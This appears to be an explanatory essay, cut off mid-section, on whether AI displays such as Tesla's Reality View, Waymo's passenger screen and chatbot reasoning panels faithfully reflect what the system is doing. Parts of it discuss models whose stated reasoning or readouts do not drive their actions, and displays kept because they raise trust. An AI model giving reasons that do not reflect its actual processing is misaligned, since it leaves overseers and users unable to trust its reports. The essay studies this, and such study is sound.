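# Do the displays AI products show their users reflect what the system is doing, or are they marketing?

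## What would it mean for a display to be faithful to the system behind it?

Many AI products have displays, which are pictures or running accounts, made for users, of what the system perceives, thinks or weighs. Tesla's owner's manual for the Model Y describes a part of the screen that shows the road and the car's surroundings when the self-driving feature is on. Chatbots often have a panel, usually headed with some form of the word "thinking", where text scrolls by before the answer arrives. Some medical software lays a heat map over a scan, with warm colours on the regions that are meant to have influenced the result most. A display is faithful if it matches what the system represents or does, even if the system is wrong about the world.

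### What there is to show

Nearly all of these products run on neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. The input arrives as numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, distances from a laser sensor or codes for pieces of words. Each unit, or neuron, in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. For a whole layer this is h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the weights, b the constants and σ the function. If σ turns negative numbers into zero, a neuron with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 4 computes 1 − 3 + 4 and passes on 2. With a constant of 1, the sum would be −1 and the neuron would pass on 0. The next layer takes these results as its input, and so on until the last layer produces a driving path, a next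 word or the probability of a tumour. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, are the network's internal state.

A training program, not a person, sets a model's weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, over a very large number of examples, in whatever direction lowers the error. Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these systems.

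A company could display a system's raw activations, but users would learn nothing from unlabelled numbers, so someone has to translate them first. Labelling each neuron does not work. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network holds more features than its internal state has dimensions, because each feature is a direction in the space of activations (a particular mixture of many neurons) and the directions overlap a little. This is still a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Some of what a network represents may also have no name in any human language.

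### Four steps from state to screen

Translating what a system is doing into a display involves reading out data, selecting from it, simplifying it and drawing the result. Each step can lose something or add something that was never in the system.

**Reading out** turns the internal state into output that people can understand, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Some systems also use this readout to choose their actions, for instance when it is a list of objects that also goes to the route planner. In others, the readout is a side branch that plays no part in choosing actions. Researchers often build such a branch by training a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict some property from the system's activations.

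A probe can miss information that affects a model's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of language models that tested 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, an internal vector steered the output even though three decoding tools, including a probe, had failed to recover the answer. A probe can also appear to find a property the network never encoded, because a complex enough probe may work out the property itself or even construct it from noise. The usual check, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is little evidence that the network encodes the property.

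An interface may also have no connection to the system that is acting. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has put Google's Gemini assistant in its new Ojai vehicles, and according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), the assistant operates independently of the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. If a rider asked it why the car had just braked, it could give a sensible answer, but that answer would not be based on data from the driving system.

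**Selecting** means choosing which readouts reach the user. In a talk published by the Institute of Design as *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025), Powell, Waymo's head of user-experience design, said that the car's software recognises a very wide range of objects and that the designers choose which to show. When an object is missing from the screen, a user cannot tell whether the designers left it out or the system missed it. The team also added building shapes from an outside source, Google Maps, after riders asked why they saw no buildings on the screen.

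**Simplifying** reduces each chosen item to a few attributes. If a network gives one object a 55% probability of being a pedestrian and another 99%, and the screen draws both as the same solid figure, it shows more certainty than the system has.

**Drawing** gives the item its shape, colour and movement, or its wording. Waymo at first drew nearby cars from the laser sensor's own points. Laser light only bounces off surfaces that face the sensor, so the cars looked half-finished, and riders concluded that the vehicle could not see very well. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview with Powell, describes how Waymo replaced the points with flat blue boxes. The boxes include sides that the laser did not reach. The points were closer to the raw data, but they seem to have left riders with a less accurate belief about what the vehicle could see than the boxes did, at least if Waymo's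 engineers are right about how far the sensors reach.

Ordinary charts have the same weakness. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) traces how errors enter at every stage, from data collection to the reader's own assumptions, and how a later choice can hide an earlier error. In its example, a chart of total world energy use drops sharply in 2012, but a chart of averages from the same data rises sharply. Neither change happened, because most countries' figures for 2012 were missing and the remaining ones came from heavy users of energy.

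### Four questions that come apart

It helps to ask four separate questions about a display. Is it right about the world? Is it faithful to the system? Does it include everything that matters to the system's behaviour? Does the system use the information in it, so that removing or changing that information would alter what the system does?

Suppose a car approaches an empty crossing and its network wrongly detects a pedestrian. The screen draws the pedestrian, and the car brakes. The display is faithful to the system although it is wrong about the road. It is also useful, since it shows why the car stopped.

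A display can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a real pedestrian is on the crossing. The network detects her and the screen draws her in the right place, but the planner, the part of the system that chooses the path, doesn't use that detection. A rider looking at the screen will naturally conclude that the car is about to yield. A display can also fail by omission, for example if it shows five vehicles correctly but leaves out the cyclist the car is steering around.

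The ignored pedestrian is an invented case, but researchers have measured something similar in language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), they took trials on which a model had answered wrongly and trained a probe on its final layer to predict the right answer. In one setting the probe was right about 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The correct answer was recoverable from the model's internal state, but the model did not use it. A display based on that probe would mostly have shown the right answer while the model gave a wrong one.

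To find out whether information is used, one has to interfere with it. In a method called amnesic probing, researchers take the direction w along which a probe finds a property and subtract that component from the activations h:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They then let the network continue running from h̃. If its behaviour changes, the removed information probably mattered, though the subtraction may also have damaged something else. If its behaviour stays the same, the information may still matter because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may also store it elsewhere.

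Inspecting the display cannot replace this kind of test. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

Showing that users perform better with a display doesn't establish that the display is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly marks the words a model relied on, but highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

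### Putting numbers on it

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two terms from formal logic to study how a music recommender should explain itself. Soundness is how far each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). Their recommender chose songs with a hundred decision trees. An explanation based on a single one-question tree was less sound, and one that left out some of the listeners whose tastes had shaped the choice was less complete.

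When the items can be listed, both ideas can be written as fractions. Let S be the items the system represents, D the items on display and A the items the system acts on. A third fraction, causal coverage, is the share of A that the user can see.

In a made-up example, a car is at a junction. S has 20 items and A has 4. The car's screen shows 12 items, 11 of them in S and 3 in A.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
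|---|---|---|
| Soundness | share of D that lies in S | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |
| Completeness | share of S that lies in D | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| Causal coverage | share of A that lies in D | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The low figure for completeness may be mostly harmless, since eight of the nine missing items could be parked cars in a side street. The causal coverage of 0.75, though higher, could reflect a much more serious omission, because the ninth missing item affects the driving and might be the reason for a swerve. Counting gives every item the same weight, so someone still has to look at what is missing. Also, only 3 of the 12 things on the screen affect what the car does next, and unless the screen marks them, the rider can't tell which.

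None of the three measures involves the outside world. The phantom pedestrian raises all three because it is in S, D and A.

Drawing up the lists is the hard part. According to the account in *Representation in large language models* (2025), an item belongs in S if the internal state carries information about it and the system can use that information. If a car's software keeps an explicit list of objects, researchers can mostly read S from that list. A network that turns sensor data directly into a driving path has no such list, so researchers have to infer S with probes and A with interventions, and both methods introduce errors. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their results vary with the task and the model. The fractions will therefore usually be estimates, but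 they do measure faithfulness by degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. An explanation is an approximation and by definition loses something, so a strict test of faithful or unfaithful would fail nearly every display.

### When is a display marketing?

A display is marketing if a company chose it, or kept it, for its effect on trust or sales rather than for what it lets users know. By this definition an accurate display can still be marketing, though people often use the word to mean "fake". The definition depends on the company's reasons, and evidence of those remains in the versions designers tried, the figures they compared and the version they dropped. The most telling evidence is a case where the company had two versions and kept the one that earned more trust but informed users less.

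In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) lists eight purposes an explanation can serve and asks who benefits from each. Two of them involve explanations that are given to users but benefit the company that deploys the system. One is to make users comfortable enough to keep using the system, and the other is to get them to do something, such as make a purchase. Weller's worry about comfort rests on a 1978 experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library copying machine. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". If an empty reason works that well, a company that wants calm users has little need for a faithful display.

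A faithful display may still have a commercial motive. Weller observes that a company can choose, from a large set of faithful explanations, the one that serves its own goals. A screen that drew only the objects a car detects most reliably would score a perfect 1 for soundness, but its sole purpose could still be to reassure. A display can also be badly unfaithful because of a software fault, with no commercial motive, so the motive can't be inferred from the display alone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes a related point about plausibility, which it treats as an incentive of whoever does the explaining and not as a property of the explanation.

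Waymo's display of traffic cones shows how mixed the motives can be. Early riders were nervous around roadworks and wondered whether the car understood them. The designers began to show the cones that the software was already detecting, and trust rose. In the Institute of Design talk, Powell calls this "probably the one feature that has paid significantly high dividends". That describes the feature as an investment, and the design team's declared aim was trust. But the cones also answered a question that riders had, apparently truthfully, so on this evidence they don't meet the definition of marketing. To settle the question, we would need an example of a true detail that made riders more anxious, and a record of whether Waymo left it on the screen.

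## Does a self-driving car's screen show what the car is acting on?

Waymo's software was already detecting traffic cones before Waymo added them to its screen. Whether a detected object affects the driving depends on how engineers built the software, so the same drawing of a pedestrian can show something that one car is acting on and another has only detected.

### Two ways to build a driving system

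In a modular system, one program detects the objects around the car, another predicts how they will move, and a planner chooses a path around them. If we leave out the prediction step and write x for the sensor data, the system computes

objects = detect(x)

path = plan(objects)

The screen can draw the same list of objects that the planner receives. Carmakers have worked this way for nearly a decade, according to 钛媒体's *四大工程秘密* (2026), a technical article on a Chinese technology news site. The driving computer sends boxes, object types and lane lines to the chip behind the cabin screen, where a 3D graphics engine like those used in video games replaces each item with a ready-made model. If the detector misses a cyclist, the screen shows an empty lane and the planner treats it as empty. A cyclist missing from the screen is therefore a warning that the car hasn't detected them, unless the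 designers chose not to draw cyclists. However, the screen only shows what the planner could have used, and most of it may have no effect on the car's path, as in the earlier junction example.

An end-to-end driving model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path, with no hand-written steps in between. It has no list of objects on the way to the path, so a list for the screen has to come from a side branch:

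z = encode(x)

path = drive(z)

objects = read(z)

Here z is the network's internal state. If an engineer deleted a pedestrian from the list while the car was moving, the modular system's planner would lose the pedestrian and the car might drive straight on. The end-to-end system's path would stay the same, because the line that computes it does not use the list.

The branch can still affect the driving indirectly, through training. Engineers often train both outputs together by minimising a combined error,

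L = L_drive + λ · L_objects

where λ sets how much mistakes about objects count. Training then adjusts the shared encoder to reduce both kinds of mistake. An encoder that has to support a good list of pedestrians probably keeps more information about pedestrians in z, and the driving branch can use that information. So the car may drive better because engineers once trained it to list objects, even if it never consults the list on the road.

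### What Tesla has said about its network

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route while a driver watches. In version 12, a single end-to-end neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024). Tesla's *Article 39*, which lists the ways FSD departs from a United Nations rule on driver assistance, similarly describes the core of the system as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving.

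Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in an October 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, that the network "no longer is doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. It takes in video and outputs the next action. Engineers can still prompt the same model to predict other things, such as objects, traffic lights, signs, road boundaries and 3D occupancy, a map of which parts of the surrounding space are filled. They can also ask it in plain language why it made a decision. He said these outputs help engineers interpret the model and give some assurance about safety.

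Sawyer Merritt (2025), a Tesla investor with a large following on X, summarised this part of the talk by writing that the auxiliary predictions "don't drive the car" but help engineers with debugging. That is a fair description of the car on the road, but it makes the predictions sound less connected to the driving than Elluswamy did. Elluswamy said that only the control actions matter in the end and that "everything else is auxiliary", then added that the other outputs can be quite helpful for predicting the correct actions, which fits the combined training error above.

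Elluswamy went further in a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, posted in February 2026. He said engineers can attach probes to check what the system has learned about the world. They can also attach reasoning outputs during training and detach them when the car drives, because it has to act too quickly to produce them all. He also showed a 3D reconstruction of the street that users could move around in, and said it came from the same network that produces the control action.

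His reasons for giving up object lists also explain why a screen that draws objects will always leave something out. A list passed from detector to planner omits detail and how uncertain the detector was. He showed one car waiting for chickens to cross a road and another backing away from stationary geese. The difference lay in small cues, such as how the birds' legs moved, which a modular system would need a dedicated detector to pick up. A screen could draw every bird in the right place and still not show why one car waited and the other reversed.

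Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* raises the possibility that Tesla plays down how modular its system is because investors like the idea of a single neural network. If Tesla's cars do contain separate checks for obstacles, some of the detected objects could affect the driving more than Elluswamy's description implies. Nobody outside the company can tell from the screen whether this is so.

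Tesla's developers have had a more detailed display than its customers. Before the end-to-end versions, a well-known Tesla hacker posted footage of an "augmented reality" view for engineers, which laid the software's estimates over the camera images. The hacker, quoted by Carscoops, praised the software's detection of a stop line and mentioned that it estimated a 31% chance that the car was indoors. When the customer display shows a solid grey car, it gives no such probability.

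### Reality View

In November 2026 Tesla replaced the grey models with Reality View, part of FSD version 15, which shows the user's own car from outside, driving through a street that looks almost filmed. Tesla began sending the update to selected cars on November 21, according to *Tesla pokreće AI model od milijardu parametara u kolima* (2026), a Serbian news report. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on X that an AI model generates the video as the car drives, without the game engine that many viewers had assumed. The model has about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*.

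The fullest technical account, in 钛媒体, combines Musk's posts with the author's own reading of them. The cameras feed a network called the Universal Vision Encoder. Eighteen times a second, it turns their video and the car's own motion into a new set of numbers describing the scene. A driving model of about three billion parameters uses those numbers to produce steering, speed and gear changes, and the billion-parameter model uses the same numbers to produce the picture.

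This is the forked design from above, with a video generator in place of the object list. The generator and the driving model share their input but, as described, neither receives the other's output. A puddle on the screen is evidence that the encoder's numbers carried enough information to draw one, but the driving model might not use that information. The display therefore doesn't support 钛媒体's conclusion that the puddles, potholes and obstacles on the screen are the ones the driving model is recognising at that moment.

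The encoder's numbers may not have contained everything in the picture. The generator works like a very large probe, and a complex enough probe can add details that weren't in the numbers. Early users saw coloured lights on roadside trees, which hardly matter for steering. Either the encoder keeps a lot of information the car doesn't need, or the generator is filling in what such a street usually looks like, or both.

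#### How the model draws a frame

Video generators of the usual kind start from random noise and clean it up in many small steps, which is too slow for a car. Musk said that Tesla uses a conditional mean-flow model. At each moment t between the finished picture (t = 0) and pure noise (t = 1), there is a direction v in which the image is changing. An ordinary model learns v and follows it a little at a time. A mean-flow model learns the average direction u over a whole stretch from r to t:

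u = 1/(t − r) · ∫ v dτ, taken from r to t

With y for the image, it can then cover the stretch in one jump:

y_r = y_t − (t − r) · u

Setting t = 1 and r = 0 takes it from noise to a finished picture in one step. "Conditional" means the encoder's numbers are also used to calculate u, so the picture should match the street outside.

According to 钛媒体, the model starts each picture from the last one it generated rather than from pure noise. It adds some noise to that picture and cleans up the result using the latest numbers from the encoder. This makes flicker less likely, but it can also carry errors from one picture to the next. If the model has drawn a bollard that isn't there, the bollard is part of the starting point for the next picture. If a pedestrian drops out of the encoder's numbers, a trace of them remains in the old picture, and the model might keep drawing them for a while. How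 often such errors persist would depend on how much noise Tesla adds and how strongly the encoder's numbers influence the new picture.

The picture may also lag behind the road. By Musk's figures, the model produces one eight-frame clip for every four updates from the encoder, and the clips play at 36 frames a second. Four updates at 18 a second take 0.222 seconds, as do eight frames at 36 a second, so each clip ends just as the next is due. Because there are twice as many frames as updates, the model has to work out some of the movement in between. If it must finish a clip before the clip can play, the picture also runs at least a fifth of a second behind the road, unless the model draws the scene slightly ahead. A car at 50 km/h covers about three metres in that time. In the February talk, Elluswamy said that Tesla's system sends 36 control commands a second, which would be eight during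 one clip. The car could therefore begin to brake before the reason for braking appears on the screen.

#### What it can invent

The screen shows the car from above and behind, a view none of its cameras has, so the model has to generate the car's roof, the reflections on its paint and the far sides of other vehicles. Most of these invented details are harmless. But early testers noticed that the lettering on road signs drifted and changed shape as the car approached, evidently because the model was generating something that looked like writing instead of copying the sign. A driver who relied on the screen for a temporary speed limit could see a number that no camera had recorded.

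Generated video can also omit things. Musk linked the quality of Reality View to a world model, a network that Tesla uses to simulate driving for training and testing, and 钛媒体 describes the model in the car as a smaller version of it. In February, Elluswamy showed an example in which the simulator re-created an old incident, including the pedestrian and the dog, but left out a stop sign. He said the sign wasn't the important detail in that test, which was reasonable because the test was about the pedestrian. But a driver looking at a screen hasn't agreed that some details don't matter. The simulator had a different task from the car's display, so the example doesn't give an error rate for Reality View, but it does show that a closely related model left a stop sign out of an otherwise convincing street.

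The old screen could also be inaccurate. Its graphics engine could only place models from a fixed set, so an unusual vehicle had to appear as something else or not at all. The new model can draw objects that nobody at Tesla labelled, and its pictures may well be closer to what the encoder represents. However, it draws everything with the same realism, so a shape that might be a child or a bin will usually appear as a sharp picture of one or the other.

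#### What reviewers and critics noticed

The view also shows some of the car's own plans. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a floating arrow that shows which roundabout exit the car will take and another mark that shows the parking space it has chosen. The encoder describes the surroundings, so these marks presumably come from the driving model or the navigation system. Drivers can check them more easily than anything else on the screen, by watching whether the car does what they show, but the marks don't explain why the car chose that exit or space.

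Nedelea also recounts a drive of about 25 minutes by Merritt, whose enthusiasm for Tesla may bias his account. On this drive, the screen showed which parking space the car had picked, but tapping another space did nothing. Merritt had to take over, select the space and switch FSD back on, after which the car parked there. He said that in a car park, the car braked for someone running across its path before he had seen them. That is some evidence about the driving, but not about whether the screen showed the person when the car braked.

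DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'*, objects to the whole idea because it invites drivers to look at the screen when they should be watching the road. The objection is serious for a car with FSD (Supervised), though it would be minor for a robotaxi, because Tesla tells drivers in its release notes to stay attentive and says that the feature does not make the car autonomous. A driver who supervises by watching generated video is checking the system against its own encoder, so if the encoder misses a cyclist, the driver can find out only by looking at the road.

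### Waymo's screen

Waymo's passengers see a much plainer picture, with simple shapes for road users, the outlines of buildings, and short status messages such as "yielding to pedestrians". The software behind it combines the two designs. Understanding AI described three connected networks, based on Waymo's papers and an interview with its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov.

A sensor fusion encoder, built to be fast and precise, matches distances from the laser sensor to pixels in the camera images and divides the scene into dozens of objects, such as vehicles, pedestrians, traffic cones and fire hydrants. A vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini processes the scene as a whole and helps with rare or complicated situations. Both send their results to a world decoder, which determines what the car should do.

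Waymo also trains its system end to end, passing errors back from the decoder through the other two networks. Dragomir Anguelov, a Waymo researcher, has pointed out that the term describes a way of training rather than a structure. So a company can call its system "end-to-end" whether or not the system has a list of objects between the sensors and the steering.

Waymo's encoder produces a list of objects, which the decoder receives. If the passenger screen draws from that list, as design chief Ryan Powell's remarks about choosing among recognised objects suggest, then a pedestrian shown on the screen is also part of the input to the driving decision. There is no such assurance for the objects drawn in Reality View. Waymo's engineers can also use the list to test perception separately, by comparing the objects on it with those that were really there.

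But the screen shows only a small part of what the decoder gets. Waymo no longer relies on programmers to decide what to record about each object, and Dolgov said that no fixed set of variables is enough for good driving. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo uses a method from one of its 2024 research papers, which represents each object as a string of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself. For a pedestrian, some of those numbers might reflect the position of the head, arms and legs. The passenger sees the same standard figure whether the person is stepping off the kerb or looking at a phone.

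The vision-language model's contribution is even harder to show. If a police officer is waving traffic around a crash, the screen can correctly show a person, some cones and a stopped vehicle, but the car's next move depends on what the officer's gesture means, which isn't an object.

Waymo's status messages partly fill this gap, and they make a stronger claim than a drawing does. "Yielding to pedestrians" gives a cause, so it is true only if the car would have moved on without the pedestrians. Software could produce the same words with a simple rule, such as showing the message whenever the car is stationary and a pedestrian is near its path. The rule would usually be right, but if the car had stopped for a cyclist while someone happened to be standing at the crossing, the message would be wrong and the passenger would have no reason to doubt it.

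### When the screen and the road disagree

Tesla owners and critics have reported objects that flicker, move about or fail to appear on the screen. These reports are hard to assess, partly because of who makes them. A public-relations firm working for a critic of Tesla guided one widely cited ride, and such a guide would tend to choose roads where the system does badly. Owners who post videos have an incentive to show odd footage because it attracts viewers.

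"Ghost" videos, which some drivers visit cemeteries to film, are an example. *Tesla Driver Goes Through Cemetery. Uh, What Is That On The Touchscreen?* (Gatollari, 2026) covers another owner who reported figures on the display while driving among graves. A detector could plausibly mistake an upright stone for a person sometimes, and people who look for such errors will find more of them.

If the report is accurate, the display showed people in the cemetery who weren't there, but it may have correctly shown what the software detected. If the car slowed for each figure, the false detection, or whatever produced it, probably also affected the driving. If the car kept a steady speed, the driving model may have treated the figure as too unlikely or too far from the path to matter, or the figure may have existed only in the branch of the software that feeds the screen. A video of the screen alone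 can't show which explanation is right.

Flickering is also an unreliable sign of what the car is acting on. Suppose a branch gives an object probabilities of 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 in three successive moments, and the screen draws only objects above 0.50. The object appears, vanishes and reappears, although the estimate has barely changed. A planner that received the probabilities could still respond smoothly. Designers can also smooth the picture so that it looks steady while the estimates jump around. Reality View smooths its picture by reusing earlier frames, so a decline in complaints about flicker would not show that Tesla's perception had improved.

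### Do the screen and the driving fail together?

A sensible defence of readouts is that if the screen and the driving model depend on the same encoder, they will usually miss the same things. A screen that looks right is then evidence that the car has the information it needs to drive. Elluswamy's case for his 3D reconstructions relies on a similar argument, since he stressed that they came from the same network as the control action.

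Whether the defence works depends on where the errors arise. In a hypothetical 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the encoder misses the pedestrian in two, so neither branch can respond. In three others, the encoder detects the pedestrian but the driving branch doesn't use that information. In another three, the car drives correctly but the picture branch leaves the pedestrian out.

| What happens | Encounters |
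|---|---|
| The car fails to respond | 5 |
| The screen leaves the pedestrian out | 5 |
| Both happen | 2 |

The screen omits the pedestrian in 0.5% of all encounters. When the car fails, the screen omits the pedestrian 40% of the time, which is 80 times as often. The two would therefore tend to fail together, but in three of the car's five failures, the screen would show the pedestrian clearly and the driver would have no warning.

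These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. The defence is good if nearly all serious errors begin in the shared encoder, but weak if many begin after the fork. In version 15, about three billion of the driving model's parameters come after the fork, so the model could easily make mistakes there that the picture wouldn't reflect. Tesla has not published the size of the encoder, and we couldn't work out where the errors begin from size alone.

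The defence also needs a picture branch that shows when the encoder has missed something. A list of objects does this fairly well, because an undetected pedestrian is absent from it. A video generator has learned to produce complete and believable streets, so when information is missing it will still draw something, most likely empty road or whatever was in the previous frame, and both look normal.

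Tesla could find out how often this happens. Elluswamy said his team keeps recordings of past failures, including one in which the car passed too close to a pedestrian, and replays them with newer networks. The team could run the picture model on the same recordings and count the failures in which the screen showed the pedestrian, cyclist or obstacle that the car did not respond to properly.

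## What do experiments show about which objects and reasons move a driving model?

Replaying failures can show that the display doesn't match the driving, but not why a car planned a particular manoeuvre. To find out why, researchers change whatever the display presents as the cause and run the model again. They can remove a pedestrian from the camera image, or replace the model's written reason with another. If the planned path stays the same, the pedestrian or the reason probably had no effect on it, although something else in the scene may have been enough on its own to make the car brake.

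Outsiders can only experiment on models they can run themselves. Many of the experiments use Alpamayo, a family of driving models that the chip company NVIDIA has released for anyone to download. An Alpamayo model has two parts. The first takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short reason, for example that the car will stop for someone on the crossing. The second computes the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the second part can use everything the first has stored while working, including what it computed for the written reason. So the reason can affect the path, unlike a list of objects produced on a side branch.

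### Erasing objects from the street

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tested Alpamayo 1 on 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. They located the objects in each front-camera image, then used an image generator to replace them, one at a time, with plausible background. If they had simply covered each object with a black box, the model might have reacted to the box. They made 3,062 edited images, about 15 per scene.

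Alpamayo builds each path from random noise, so two runs on the same image give slightly different results. The researchers therefore averaged several paths for each image. With p for the average path on the original image, q for the one on the edited image and T for the number of points along each, they calculated

average deviation = (1/T) · Σ ‖q_t − p_t‖

final deviation = ‖q_T − p_T‖

Suppose a path has three points, and erasing a van shifts them by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres. The average deviation is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1.1)/3 = 0.6 metres and the final deviation is 1.1 metres. Neither figure shows whether the new path is better or worse.

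| Object | Number erased | Mean average deviation (m) | Scenes in which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 48 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 1 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 78 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0 |

Traffic lights moved the path more than cars did on average, although they take up much less of the image. The high figure for fire hydrants comes from only 17 hydrants. Individual effects also varied widely around the averages. A quarter of the cars moved the path by about five centimetres or less, but one moved it by 7.8 metres.

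Size explains some of the pattern. The top-ranked object in a scene covered about 38,700 pixels on average, and the second about 13,900. Large vehicles may well matter more to a driver, but painting one out also changes more of the picture. Painting out an equally large patch of plain background would help separate the two effects.

The mean deviation was 0.758 metres for red lights and 0.229 metres for green ones. This makes sense, because a car waiting at a red light may have no other reason to stay still, while a car passing a green light would probably keep going without it. The colour check worked for only 119 of the 531 lights.

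Some results are much harder to explain. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, the only one in the whole set. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. These could be real quirks of the model or just noise. Panda and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and only 39.7% of the top-three objects stayed in the top three. With about 15 objects in a scene, chance alone would keep roughly 20% in the top three from one run to the next. The rankings therefore contain some information, but a screen that used them to highlight "the most important object" would often highlight a different one if the software ran again.

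A large deviation also doesn't mean the model was right to respond to the object. For 49.3% of the objects, erasing them brought the best of the model's paths closer to what the human driver had done.

The model had less information than it would in normal driving. It received a single still image and the other cameras were blank, so it couldn't tell from the image whether a pedestrian was walking or standing. The preprint is also unfinished. A sentence about buses still has "X, Y" where the figures should be, and the text gives 14.6% as the share of top-three objects that stayed in the top three, while the table has 39.7%.

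#### What removal misses

Erasing one object at a time can make a real cause look irrelevant. In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) describe a car waiting at a T-junction to turn left while two vehicles approach. If researchers erase either vehicle, the car still waits for the other, so both score zero for relevance.

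Their solution is to start with an empty road and add one object at a time. Each of the two vehicles then makes the car wait, so both count as relevant. This method has the opposite weakness, since it misses objects that matter only in combination. A traffic cone might have no effect on an otherwise empty road but a large effect when a lorry blocks the other way round it.

The method was tested in simulation on Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one case another vehicle stopped to give way, and Autoware planned exactly the same path as on an empty road. People who label driving scenes by hand would tend to mark that vehicle as important. A designer who relied on the same intuition would highlight it, even though it had no effect on the plan.

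#### Inside the model

Panda and colleagues also measured how much each erasure changed Alpamayo's internal state at the point where processing passes from the first part to the second. They split the cases at the median for this change, and did the same for the change in the path's accuracy. If the two changes were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain 25% of the cases. Instead, both changes were above the median in 33% of cases and both were below it in 33%, leaving about 17% in each of the other two groups.

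A display based on a readout at that point would therefore be only a rough guide to what affects the path. In one mismatched group, the internal state changed noticeably but the path's accuracy hardly did, much like the pedestrian whom the network detects and the planner ignores. In the other group, the path's accuracy changed with almost no change in the internal state at the handover. The second part can draw on much more than the measured point, so the influence could have reached it another way.

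### Can the models tell which objects matter?

A car approaches a junction with a green light. A pedestrian is standing by the crossing and there is a parked car on the hard shoulder. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, use this scene to distinguish three kinds of object:

- An **active** object is affecting the car now. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or change of heading would be different. The green light is active.
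- A **dormant** object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second through a single physically possible change. The pedestrian could step onto the crossing.
- A **distractor** is visible but neither active nor dormant, like the parked car.

Even strong AI models have trouble telling these three kinds apart. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the cause-and-effect diagrams for the benchmark, and human reviewers corrected 46% of them. Most corrections changed an object's status, usually from a cause to a distractor.

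The finished benchmark has 7,285 questions, which the researchers put to ten driving models and three general-purpose models that accept images. The best, a general-purpose model called Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four driving models did worse than guessing. One of them, Alpamayo 1.5, got 36.9%, although the scoring program counted any answer it couldn't parse as wrong.

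Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan noticeably more accurate paths. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and the error in the path was about −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths and came seventh on the questions. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.6 and 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether the reasoning affects the path within any one model.

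The researchers came closer to answering that question by describing a change to the scene, such as the light turning red, and asking for a new path. ORION, a research model, gave practically the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 34.0%, and its path changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8%. The camera images still showed the original scene, however, and a driving model that gives the images more weight than a sentence may be safer. The drawback is that its own sentences then reveal little about why it drives as it does.

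### Putting false reasons into the model

In an appendix, Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with false reasons. They used a scene in which the car was accelerating straight through a green light and wrote five texts for it. One warned of a pedestrian near the crossing, another called for emergency braking at a red light, and the others called for hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the reasoning determined the car's path, the five paths should have spread apart.

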